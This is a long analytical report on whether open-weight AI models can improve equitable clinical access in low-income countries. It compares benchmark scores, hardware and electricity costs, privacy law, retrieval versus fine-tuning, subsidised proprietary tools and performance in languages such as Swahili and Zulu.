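Whether an open model is "good enough", as the first premise requires, depends on the alternative. Kimi K3 trailed the best proprietary model on HealthBench Professional but scored higher than physicians did. Advocates need only the comparison with physicians or, where there are none, the easier comparison with having no physician at all. However, a clinic's own hardware will usually run a much smaller model than Kimi K3. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence about smaller models. The researchers gave 326,100 exam questions to 172 open models, and a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters did about as well as very large general-purpose ones. But they tested no proprietary models, 99.9% of the questions were in Chinese, and they warn that exam results are not evidence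 of readiness for patient care.

### What "equitable access" could mean

People use "access" for at least four different things, and the premises bear on them unequally.

| Meaning | A clinic has it when | Premises that matter most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | it can afford the model and whatever the model runs on | 2 |
| Availability | its staff can open and use the tool, whatever their country, connection or licence | 3, 4 |
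| Quality in use | the answers are right for its own patients, in their language and with the drugs in stock | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Health outcomes | its patients recover more often or fall ill less | 6, and through it all the others |

DeepSeek's weights are free, but a clinic needs a computer able to run them to use them locally. Access to a model also does not guarantee better outcomes. *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a Kenyan trial in which an AI system for clinicians made no significant difference to treatment failure within 14 days.

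Wu and colleagues' case is strongest on price for individual users and on availability. But their conclusion about health equity depends on the sixth premise, for which there is little evidence from any kind of model. *Promise to Practice*, a review by a working group of the Consortium of Universities for Global Health, finds that real-world evaluation of health AI is insufficient. Funders seem to agree. The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) reports that the foundation and two other charities are putting $60 million into locally led evaluations in LMICs, starting with tools that support decisions in primary and community care.

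"Equitable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the worst-off clinics improve or that the gap between them and the best-off narrows. Open models could do the first without the second. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that some hospitals can run a 671-billion-parameter model while others can run only a 70-billion-parameter one, which may preserve or deepen existing disparities. For a patient with no doctor nearby, the first meaning surely matters more, and a modest model that helps would satisfy it.

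### What self-hosting changes for patient data

Bi and colleagues make the strongest claim for local control. They write that proprietary cloud services "fundamentally conflict" with privacy rules such as HIPAA, the American law on health information, and that open models "eliminate these concerns entirely".

The first half of this is wrong under American law. HIPAA allows an outside company to process patient records if it signs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds it to protect them. (Bi and colleagues come closer to this earlier in the paper, where they limit the prohibition to cloud services "without proper safeguards".) *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI's help page for its product for individual clinicians, says that users can sign such an agreement in the settings, that they must not enter identifiable patient information without one, and that OpenAI does not train its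 models on what they enter. With an agreement in place, an American doctor can therefore lawfully use a proprietary model on patient records.

In other countries the law can favour local control much more. Iyer's *How AI can help bridge healthcare gaps worldwide* gives the example of Rwanda, whose 2021 data-protection law requires organisations to store personal data inside the country by default and restricts transfers abroad without explicit authorisation. A Rwandan clinic that runs a model on its own computer automatically complies with the storage rule, while one that sends notes to a server abroad needs permission, however well the server's operator protects them.

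Self-hosting means no outside company receives the text, keeps a copy or can change its terms later. But intruders can still break into the clinic's network, and staff can still look at records they have no reason to see. Bi and colleagues cite the average cost of a healthcare data breach, $9.77 million, as a reason to run models locally, but that figure is not evidence that a hospital's own computers are harder to break into than a cloud company's. The computers of a small clinic without security staff may well be easier to break into.

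Nor do open weights by themselves protect anything. What matters is who runs the model:

| Arrangement | Who receives the patient's details | What protects them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight model on the clinic's own hardware | nobody outside the clinic | the clinic's own security |
| Open-weight model on a hosting company's servers | the hosting company | the contract, and the law where the servers are |
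| Free website of an open-weight developer | the developer | its terms of use |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians with a signed agreement | OpenAI | the agreement and HIPAA |
| Consumer health app from a proprietary developer | the app's owner | its terms of use; HIPAA usually does not apply |

The American law firm Epstein Becker Green explains that HIPAA covers clinical and professional settings but typically not products sold directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT Health.

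A hosted open model therefore gives a clinic little more privacy than a proprietary model under contract, though the clinic can look for a host in its own country, and the model's developer never has to see the data. Under a law like Rwanda's, sending a record to a foreign host is a transfer abroad even if the model's weights are open.

Wu and colleagues blur this distinction. They argue that open models protect privacy because hospitals can install them locally, and also that these models reach poor patients because anyone with a smartphone can use them for free. But a patient who types symptoms into DeepSeek's free website sends them to DeepSeek. To keep them private, the patient would have to run a model on the phone itself, and the version that Wu and colleagues say fits on an iPhone has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the full model.

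A health ministry or local company could instead run one open model in a national data centre for many clinics. This would satisfy a rule that data must stay in the country and spare each clinic from buying a GPU. Africa currently has little capacity for this. According to Iyer, it has more than 18% of the world's people but 1.3% of the world's data-storage capacity, and 152 of the world's more than 8,000 data centres. Companies with proprietary models could also host them in national data centres, and Microsoft has helped develop a data centre in Kenya, but a ministry with open weights does not have to wait for a model's owner to offer it in the country.

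Local conditions hamper both on-site and remotely hosted models. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence*, a paper on children's medical imaging, lists unreliable power, weak connectivity and limited computing as barriers. Weak connectivity favors running the model on site, but limited computing makes that harder, and unreliable power is a problem for either approach.

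### Adapting a model to local guidelines

The third premise also includes adaptation, which is desirable because guidelines, common diseases and available drugs differ between countries. Ahmed and Othman, in *The AI Health Arms Race*, cite a study of hospitals in the United Kingdom and Vietnam in which clinical AI models trained on data from a high-income country did significantly worse in the poorer one.

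A clinic can adapt a language model by retrieval, without changing its weights. Software splits the national guidelines into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose a nurse asks how to treat malaria in a woman who is ten weeks pregnant. The software converts her question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest and gives them to the model with the question. The model answers from those passages and can cite them, so the nurse can check the answer against them. When the ministry revises the guideline, the clinic replaces the file.

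Fine-tuning changes the weights instead. The hospital collects examples, such as local questions with approved answers or past records with the final diagnosis, and trains the model further on them. This can teach the model which diseases are common in the area or how local doctors abbreviate. Fine-tuning needs more data, computing and skill than retrieval, and each change in the guideline may require another round of training. The model also cannot cite a source for what it has learned this way. Models can memorise parts of their training text, so a hospital that shares weights fine-tuned on patient records may also share some of the records.

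On LiveMedBench, a tool that searched published literature nearly doubled the score of the small Qwen3-14B but hardly changed that of GPT-5.2. Retrieval therefore seems most useful for the small models that a clinic could run itself, although Qwen with the tool still scored less than half as much as GPT-5.2 without it. Retrieval might help more with national guidelines from a country that the models have read little about, but the tool did not search guidelines, so this test cannot show that.

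There is less evidence on fine-tuning with local data. Khalid, Hasheminasab and Eade (2025), in *Ensuring Equity in AI*, report that training on local patient records improved the performance of health-specific models in South Asia, a gain of the kind Wu and colleagues predict. But this does not show that a locally trained model would outperform a stronger general one. Bi and colleagues note that models trained further on medical text have not consistently beaten general-purpose models, which fits the modest gains in Medmarks.

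Retrieval also works with proprietary models, so it gives open models less of an advantage than advocates suggest. OpenAI's clinician product searches medical literature and guidelines and cites what it finds. Open-weight models offer more control. ChatGPT selects the sources for each question, whereas a clinic that runs its own retrieval decides which documents the model sees. The clinic can also test the whole system once and know that the underlying model will stay the same. A strong general model may need less adapting, however. OpenAI measured no errors for GPT-5 on the part of HealthBench Consensus about local conditions, although a benchmark that covers many countries does not replace testing against one country's guidelines.

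### Free and subsidised proprietary tools

The argument for open models often compares them with proprietary models, and the comparison assumes that proprietary models will not reach the same people. Wu and colleagues say that proprietary models serve users who can pay, but this is no longer true of general chatbots, since free users of ChatGPT also get a recent model. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that people in underserved rural communities in the United States send nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week, and that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they measure use, not whether the answers helped.

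ChatGPT for Clinicians is also free, and GPT-5.4 does better on HealthBench Professional inside it than on its own. But OpenAI admits only physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States, who must have a licence that an outside company can verify and a National Provider Identifier, the number they use for billing. The agreement that allows patient data covers one clinician, so a clinic that wants a single agreement for all its staff has to use a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. At the launch in April 2026, Optometry Times (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to extend access to other countries, beginning with a pilot for verified clinicians through the Better Evidence Network. Six months later, EconoTimes still described the product as free to verified American professionals.

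The main offer for African clinics is Horizon 1000, which OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced in January. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), the two organizations are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and surrounding communities by 2028. The work starts in Rwanda, and Medical Device Network reports that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow. According to GeekWire, the tools are meant to help health workers with patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals, and to provide medical information in local languages.

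Divided evenly, $50 million is $50,000 per clinic over about three years, partly in technology and staff time rather than cash. That could be quite generous for a small clinic if the tools work, but the reach is small for a region that OpenAI says is short of about 5.6 million health workers. Progress is also hard to judge. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a July article from the Kigali newspaper *The New Times*, described a pilot and a plan but did not give the number of clinics already using the tools.

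Other subsidies are larger but less specific. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to health, education and economic mobility, with health in LMICs as the largest part. Quartz (2026) reports that the foundation supplies grants and programme expertise, while Anthropic supplies credits for its Claude models and technical support from its staff. Most of the health work that Anthropic describes concerns vaccines, disease forecasts and government data. The partners will "explore" support for frontline health workers. By September the foundation had promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments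 have cut from global health. Zawya reports the foundation's estimate that global health aid fell by just under 27% in 2025.

### The objection that companies built for rich countries first

Ahmed and Othman, who work in Mogadishu and Bangkok, argue that the health products technology companies launched or advanced in early 2026, including ChatGPT Health, Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health, suit rich countries. These products connect almost exclusively to the electronic records of American hospitals, assume that users can afford wearable devices and work best in English. Later launches fit this pattern. In July, OpenAI released a wider version of its consumer health product to users in the United States, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

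This is a good objection to any claim that the market will soon deliver these products to poor countries. On the evidence of 2026, the AI revolution in healthcare has not reached poor countries as quickly as rich ones, despite Bill Gates's promise that it would. American clinicians had a free product in April, while Rwanda had only a pilot. The delay may be partly legal, since a company has to verify licences and comply with privacy law separately in each country, but clinics still have to wait.

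The objection is weaker as an argument for open models. Linking software to hospital records is difficult wherever the records are on paper, whoever made the model. Open models were also trained mostly on the languages of rich or large countries, and Iyer puts the share of online content in African languages at 0.02%. Ahmed and Othman themselves mention open models only briefly, as one of several more equitable options, on the condition that someone is accountable for them.

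They also warn of "data colonialism", in which companies gather health data in poor countries and give little back. In their own survey of the products, they note that the companies promise not to train their general models on users' health data. This weakens the charge, but patients may have no way to enforce the promise in a country without a data-protection law. Self-hosting addresses this concern because the company never receives the data.

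Free and subsidised access also depends on the provider continuing to offer it. OpenAI describes its clinician product as free "at launch", and its Horizon 1000 announcement does not specify the model, where patient data will be stored or what will happen after 2028. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, its contract terms for health data, disclaims responsibility for any diagnosis or treatment, so the clinical risk does not pass to the vendor. A clinic with downloaded weights would still have its model if the company or the funder withdrew, but it would have to pay for the machine, electricity and maintenance.

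## What it takes to run an open model locally

A clinic that wants the independence of running its own model needs a machine that can hold the model's weights. Almost any recent laptop can hold the smallest models, but Kimi K3, the open-weight model with the highest score on HealthBench Professional, needs hardware that costs about $250,000. The models that are cheap to run are mostly the weaker ones. Because a machine costs the same whether or not anyone uses it, a clinic with few patients can pay more per answer on its own hardware than a proprietary service would charge.

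### Memory and its price

The size of a model's weights is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

because a byte has eight bits. At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b takes 120 × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 GB. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes 671 GB at 8 bits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, and takes 1,400 GB at 4 bits. Vast.ai, a company that rents out GPUs, gives the same figure in *Kimi K3*.

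A running model needs more memory than its weights take up, because it also stores a record of the conversation, which grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists a requirement of 80 GB for gpt-oss-120b and 16 GB for gpt-oss-20b, whose weights take 10 GB.

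| Model | Weights | Hardware that would hold it | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4 bits | 60 GB | one desktop machine with 128 GB | $3,500 to $7,901 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 bits | 671 GB | eight graphics cards with 96 GB each | $128,000 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,400 GB | sixteen of the same cards | $256,000 |

The desktop prices come from Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026), which compared the prices of six machines in their makers' US stores on 28 November. Buyers elsewhere may also pay for shipping and import duty. NVIDIA's partners sell a 64 GB version of one of these machines for $4,999, but running gpt-oss-120b on it would leave only 4 GB of memory for everything else.

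For the two larger models, the table uses NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 card. TechSpot (2026) reported in August that its price had reached $16,000, and Parvez (2026), in *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers*, gave the same price in late September. Seven cards would hold 672 GB, only one gigabyte more than DeepSeek-R1's weights, so the table counts eight to leave memory for running the model. The totals exclude the servers that house the cards. They may also be too low by now, since TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* gave $17,999 in November as the price of a newer card with only 84 GB. A hospital could instead store DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits, which would take 336 GB and four cards, or $64,000, with some loss of accuracy.

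Kimi K3's weights fit on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, which together have more than 2,000 GB of memory, although serving many users at once could take more than one server. GPU-rental companies disagree about this. Vast.ai says that such a server can run the model, while Thunder Compute says that no single server has enough memory. Vast.ai also thinks that owning one is too expensive for many teams.

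gpt-oss-120b runs faster than its size suggests. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 5 billion in this case. At 4 bits, the machine reads about 2.5 GB of weights per token instead of 60. Desktop machines of this kind have slower memory than graphics cards do, and a model that used all 120 billion parameters for every token would be painfully slow on them. The whole model still has to be in memory, because the parameters it uses change from token to token.

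A shortage of memory chips has made all this hardware more expensive. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB, cost $3,999 until February, when the company raised the price to $4,699 (*2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026). By October it was about $7,000, according to Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026). The 96 GB card cost just over $7,600 in early 2025 and has more than doubled in price since. TechSpot also cites the head of the memory maker SK Hynix, who expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year ever. Wu and colleagues describe a single upfront expense as the price of independence. For a buyer of the DGX Spark, that expense has grown by three quarters in one year, and waiting is unlikely to help soon.

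### What smaller models lose

Most clinics will have to choose among models that fit on one machine. Warner and colleagues grouped the models in Medmarks by size and averaged their win rates on the tasks with checkable answers:

| Group | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny | under 7 billion | under 3.5 GB | 0.373 |
| Small | 7 to 19 billion | 3.5 to 9.5 GB | 0.455 |
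| Medium | 20 to 40 billion | 10 to 20 GB | 0.502 |
| Large | over 40 billion, on one server | over 20 GB | 0.546 |
| Proprietary | unpublished | no download | 0.645 |

The largest increase in scores is from large open-weight models to proprietary ones, partly because of how the models were selected. The proprietary group consists of five leading models, while the large open-weight group includes weak ones such as Jamba2 Mini, which scored about 0.45. The best large open-weight model, GLM 4.7, scored 0.620.

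How much accuracy small models lose depends on the task. On LongHealth, which asks models to find and sort information in long synthetic patient records, the large models scored about 0.87 and the tiny ones between 0.57 and 0.70. On easy questions about diagnosis codes, the large models scored 0.945 and the tiny ones 0.414. On MedXpertQA, which has specialist questions with about ten options each, the scores were about 0.29 and 0.15. The gap is smaller on that test because the large models also did badly. Guessing would score about 0.10, so the tiny models had learned very little that helped them.

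Exam scores may also overstate how well small models would answer a nurse's question, which comes without options to choose from. When Warner and colleagues compared four-option and five-option versions of the same exam questions, the extra wrong option lowered the scores of small models more than those of large ones.

Choosing a good recent model can raise scores as much as moving up a size. Qwen3 4B, a tiny reasoning model whose weights take 2 GB at 4 bits, scored about 0.49, well above the average for small models. Qwen3 14B scored about 0.54, more than the average medium model, and Qwen3 30B scored 0.56, more than the average large one. Using more reasoning helps less than moving up a size. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.536 at its high reasoning setting, below the 0.552 that gpt-oss-120b scored at its low one.

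Quantisation lowers the precision of a model's weights, which lets a clinic fit a larger model into the same memory. Warner and colleagues tested the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 30B, which scored 0.532 at both its original 16 bits and 8 bits, and 0.525 at 4 bits. The loss at 4 bits was small but appeared on most of the tests, and the reasoning version lost some accuracy too. Research they cite found that the loss grows below 4 bits and is worse in small models.

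The loss of less than 0.01 is much smaller than the difference of 0.044 between the average medium and large models. A clinic with 20 GB of memory would therefore probably do better with a model of 40 billion parameters at 4 bits than with one of 20 billion at 8 bits. The evidence comes from one model family, so a clinic should still test the version it plans to use. OpenAI released gpt-oss at roughly 4 bits, so its published scores already include any loss.

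### gpt-oss against GPT-5 on diagnosis

Munim and colleagues compared the two gpt-oss models with GPT-5, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Their main test used 207 cases from Eurorad, a European library of radiology reports. All the cases dated from 2025, after the models' training data ended. The models read the patient's history and a written description of the scans, then picked a diagnosis from a list. A separate test had 130 ophthalmology questions, 39 on diagnosis and 91 on treatment and management. These questions could have several correct answers.

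| Model | Access | Radiology cases | Ophthalmology questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 88.9% | 73.8% |
| o4-mini | proprietary | 84.1% | 71.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight | 81.6% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | open-weight | 80.7% | 66.2% |

gpt-oss-120b got ten fewer radiology cases right than GPT-5 and five more ophthalmology questions. Munim and colleagues report that its lead in ophthalmology is statistically significant (P < .01), and they say the same of its five-case lead over DeepSeek-R1 in radiology. This can't be right if each case counts once. Suppose the two models disagreed on only five cases and gpt-oss-120b won all of them, which is the most favourable possibility. The exact P value would still be .06. Munim and colleagues put every case to each model three times, and they may have counted the repeats as separate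 evidence.

The choice of reasoning setting may also help the open-weight models a little. The figures for gpt-oss-120b come from its low setting in radiology and its medium setting in ophthalmology, but a clinic would have to choose a setting before knowing which worked better. gpt-oss-120b seems to have been about level with o4-mini, and the study seems too small to tell whether it was a few points better or worse than GPT-5 across both tests. The 20-billion-parameter model was clearly weaker in ophthalmology.

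Munim and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 1,895 older Eurorad cases. Its radiology score at the medium setting rose from 77.3% to 86.5%, or 19 more correct cases out of 207, which put it five cases behind GPT-5. The training and test cases came from the same library and had the same format, so some of the gain probably came from learning how Eurorad cases are structured. A hospital would need to repeat the test on its own patients to know how much of the gain carried over.

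A hard part of the work was also done before the radiology test, since an expert had described the scans in words and the list of options included the right diagnosis. A clinic without a radiologist would have neither the description nor such a list.

### Small models on a hospital's own records

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) reports tests of six open-weight models on the kind of text doctors write at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. The researchers chose models of 8 to 24 billion parameters because hospital rules kept patient data on site and their hardware was three old GPUs with 24 GB of memory each.

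The 24-billion-parameter model did not fit in the server's 72 GB of GPU memory. The GPUs could not use the 16-bit format in which developers release most models, so the software converted the weights to 32 bits. At that precision, the model takes 24 × 32 ÷ 8 = 96 GB, so part of it had to run from the server's slower main memory. On newer GPUs that support the 16-bit format, it would have taken 48 GB.

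The records were in French. The first four tasks below have numerical scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Material | Best of the six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find planted facts | 500 discharge letters | 0.998 |
| Find names, dates and other identifying details | 3,687 records | 0.34 |
| Find side effects of immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | 0.35 |
| Summarise for doctors | 40 discharge letters | 0.169 |
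| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | clinicians unhappy with readability and tone |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | no model rated "satisfied" on any criterion |

In the first task, the researchers hid two sentences in half of the letters, one saying that the dinosaur is called Jackson and the other that Jackson is purple, then asked the models what colour the dinosaur was. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost always found the answer. Most of the models also translated discharge letters into English reasonably well, but one medical model invented information in 11 of 20 letters.

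An older and far smaller type of language model scored 0.94 on identifying details, against 0.34 for the best general models. The hospital had trained it for this one task on 3,010 labelled documents. A general chatbot may be the wrong tool for a narrow job that a hospital can define and label.

The evidence is weaker for summaries and clinical advice. The summary score measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text, so it can penalise a good summary that uses different words. Three clinicians rated the clinical advice, but on only ten cases. The researchers argue that ten cases were enough because every model made clinically significant errors, which is a fair argument when deciding whether a hospital should rely on these models now. They could not run any proprietary models on the records, so the results do not measure the gap between those and the open models.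 They cite work in which GPT-4's discharge summaries had invented or missing details in about 40% of cases, so the task is hard for large models too.

The models were also fairly old. The newest general model dated from January 2025, and none was a reasoning model. In Medmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.397, while the newer Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, scored 0.502. Newer small models would probably do better in Lausanne, but the hospital's results are a good reason to test them before assuming so.

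Small models do much better when the answer is in the text they receive. Stachura, Konieczna and Nowak (2025), in *Are Smaller Open-Weight LLMs Closing the Gap to Proprietary Models*, entered a competition in which systems answer biomedical questions from supplied research papers. They gave each model the ten most relevant passages. In one round, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model run at 4 bits, scored 0.596 on questions that ask for a list, against 0.615 for GPT-4.1. A combination of five open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters scored 0.633. On yes/no questions, the same combination answered 21 of 22 correctly (95.5%), against 20 (90.9%) for a combination of three proprietary models, a difference of only one question. Stronger proprietary models have since replaced the ones tested, but the result fits the Lausanne finding on planted facts and the large gain that look-up gave Qwen3-14B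 on LiveMedBench.

### The cost of an answer

Proprietary services and companies that host open models charge per token, at one price for the text that goes in and a higher one for the text that comes out. Vercel's *Ling 3.0 Flash Sante* lists a hosted open medical model with 124 billion parameters at $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.22 per million output tokens. A question of 1,000 tokens with 2,700 tokens of reasoning and answer would cost about 0.07 cents. (The hosting company has its headquarters in China, which may matter to a clinic that wants to send patient records.)

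Self-hosting has a fixed cost instead:

cost per answer = (yearly cost of the machine + electricity + staff) ÷ answers per year

A $3,500 machine that lasts three years costs $1,167 a year. If a clinic asks it 50 questions a day, 250 working days a year, the machine alone costs 9.3 cents per answer. At 500 questions a day, it costs 0.93 cents per answer.

| Arrangement | Cost per answer |
| --- | --- |
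| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning, on rented GPUs that are never idle | 0.06 cents |
| open medical model from a hosting company | 0.07 cents |
| GLM 4.7 on rented GPUs that are never idle | 0.77 cents |
| cheapest leading proprietary models | under 0.77 cents |
| gpt-oss-120b on the clinic's own machine, 500 answers a day | 0.93 cents |
| gpt-oss-120b on the clinic's own machine, 50 answers a day | 9.3 cents |

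The rented-GPU figures come from Warner and colleagues, who assumed $2 an hour for an H100, a common data-centre GPU. GLM 4.7, the best open-weight model on their checkable tasks, cost more per question than the cheapest proprietary models, which gives the upper limit in the table. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much as the cheaper proprietary models. All these models date from around the end of 2025, and today's most expensive proprietary models may cost more. Warner and colleagues had no time to tune the software for each open-weight model, so a specialist could probably lower the rented-GPU figures.

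For 12,500 answers a year, the clinic would pay about $8 for the hosted open model, less than $96 for the cheapest proprietary models and $1,167 for its own machine. It would need about 600 answers per working day before its own machine matched the 0.77 cents per answer. Some hosted open models therefore cost a clinic less than proprietary ones, but self-hosting at low volume costs more. Nine cents an answer is still little compared with the cost of a consultation, and a clinic might reasonably pay it for the privacy and control of keeping its records in the building. A clinic that only wants the cheapest answers would be better off with a hosted model.

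Long documents strengthen the case for self-hosting slightly. Attaching a 20,000-token patient record would roughly triple the price of an answer from the hosted medical model, to 0.23 cents, and would also raise the price per answer from proprietary models. On the clinic's own machine, a long record takes more time to process but adds almost nothing to the cost.

### When a lower price per token costs more

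A model that is cheap per token can be expensive per answer if it writes more tokens. On Medmarks, GLM 4.7 used about 2,700 tokens per question, more than five times as many as GPT-5.2, and scored slightly lower. If an open-weight model costs a fraction d less per token and uses k times as many tokens, then

open-weight cost ÷ proprietary cost = (1 − d) × k

Tunguz (2026), an investor, compared the prices of leading models in July 2026, assuming nine input tokens for each output token. The median open-weight model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper.

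| Discount per token | Same number of tokens | Twice as many | Five times as many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 0.85 | 1.70 | 4.25 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A 15% discount per token disappears once the open-weight model uses 18% more tokens. If it uses five times as many, it is cheaper only if the discount exceeds 80%, which is true of DeepSeek V4 Flash but not of the median model.

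The formula exaggerates the effect of extra reasoning on cost when the question is long, because reasoning adds only to the output. If nine tenths of the proprietary model's tokens are input and output tokens cost eight times as much as input tokens, five times as much output makes the bill 2.9 times as large. After the 15% discount, the open-weight answer costs about 2.5 times as much as the proprietary one.

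Five times is the top of the range. At its medium setting, gpt-oss-120b used only slightly more tokens than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but its win rate was lower, at 0.577 compared with 0.640 and 0.624. The proprietary models Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were expensive because they reasoned at length.

On a clinic's own machine, each extra token adds to the wait. At 40 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes about 12 seconds and a 2,700-token one more than a minute. Models tend to write more on questions they get wrong, and a few models in Medmarks sometimes reached the 32,000-token limit. At that speed, such an answer would take about 13 minutes, which is too long for a nurse to wait with a patient in the room.

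### Electricity, connection and staff

Lausanne's researchers call their hospital a resource-constrained setting, and its GPUs are limited by current standards. But it has an IT department, a clinical informatics unit and a biomedical data science centre, which few rural clinics in LMICs could match. Unreliable power and weak connections also affect the choice between a local and a hosted model.

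The 96 GB graphics card draws 600 watts, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell подорожала до $16 000*. At full power for eight hours a day, it would use 4.8 kilowatt-hours, or 1,200 over 250 working days. At an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $240 a year, or $1,920 for eight cards running DeepSeek-R1. Desktop machines draw less. Electricity costs much less than the hardware, but a clinic that runs on solar panels would have to generate 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day for each card. It would also need a battery to keep a local model running during power cuts, whereas a charged phone could still reach a hosted model if the mobile network stayed up.

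Hosted models can work over a slow mobile connection, because a question and its answer are a few thousand words of text at most. But a clinic that loses its connection for hours or days also loses access to the model. A local model needs the internet mainly for the initial download. At 10 megabits per second, downloading the weights would take about 13 hours for gpt-oss-120b and about 13 days for Kimi K3, though someone could also bring them on a disk.

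Staff may cost more than either. Munim and colleagues say the burdens of running a model locally include keeping the hardware reliable, providing secure links to clinical record systems and continuing to monitor the model's behaviour. If a technician earning $10,000 a year spent half a day a week on these tasks, that would add $1,000 a year, nearly as much as the machine. Testing also takes clinicians' time. In Lausanne, four clinicians rated the translations, three rated the clinical advice and two rated the letters for patients, all before any of the models was used in patient care.

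Clinics could spread these costs by sharing a machine. Twelve clinics that each ask 50 questions a day would together reach 600 daily answers, the volume at which a $3,500 machine matches the proprietary price. They could also share the technician and the testing. But they would need a connection to the machine, so they could no longer use the model offline.

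## Performance in languages other than English

The fourth premise of the access argument is that open models work in the languages of patients who now lack care. In Spanish, the best open-weight models come close to proprietary ones. In Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, they fall further behind, and some of the small models that a clinic could run itself do worse than guessing.

### Why the language matters

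An open-weight model can perform well in Spanish, a language with plenty of digital text. In *Benchmarking Open- and Closed-Source Large Language Models in Spanish Health Specialized Examinations*, Calvera-Rayo, Verdú and colleagues (2026) gave five models two 200-question Spanish entrance exams for specialist training. On the biology exam, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 answered 98% correctly and OpenAI's o3 98.5%, a difference of one question. On the pharmacy exam they scored 89% and 96.5%, so R1 made about three times as many mistakes, though it would still have ranked first among the human candidates. The other open-weight model, Qwen3 235B, scored only 51% in pharmacy.

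Swahili and Zulu are lower-resource languages, which have little digital text and few datasets for training models. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives three likely reasons why models do worse in such languages. Developers have less general text to train on, they have less medical text, and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, may be built mainly on English. Such a tokeniser keeps common English words whole but may break a Zulu word into many fragments, which makes the word harder to process. This would also make answers slower and more expensive.

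### HealMed

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares open-weight and proprietary models using 1,000 English test items machine-translated into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Two medical experts fluent in the target language checked and corrected every translation. Of the items, 300 are multiple-choice exam questions, 300 require the model to judge whether one medical statement follows from another, and 400 require a written answer.

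The team tested five proprietary and nine open-weight models on the 600 items with fixed answers, counting Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning as two models. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, which the team classed as lower-resource, the proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84%, while the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, averaged 60%. The proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in these three languages than in the six higher-resource ones. The drop was 21.7 points for Qwen3-32B with reasoning and 13.6 to 20.8 points for the three open-weight models with medical training.

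The three languages differ widely, which the averages do not show. This table gives the best result of each kind in four of the nine languages, averaged over the six sets of questions. The last column compares two reasoning models released within two weeks of each other in April 2025.

| Language | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap | Gap between o4-mini and Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
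| English | Claude Opus 4.8, 88.8 | Qwen3-32B, 81.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Thai | Gemini 3 Flash, 86.2 | Qwen3-32B, 80.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Swahili | Gemini 3 Flash, 84.8 | Qwen3-32B, 65.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Zulu | Gemini 3 Flash, 80.9 | Gemma 3 27B, 49.8 | 31.1 | 47.2 |

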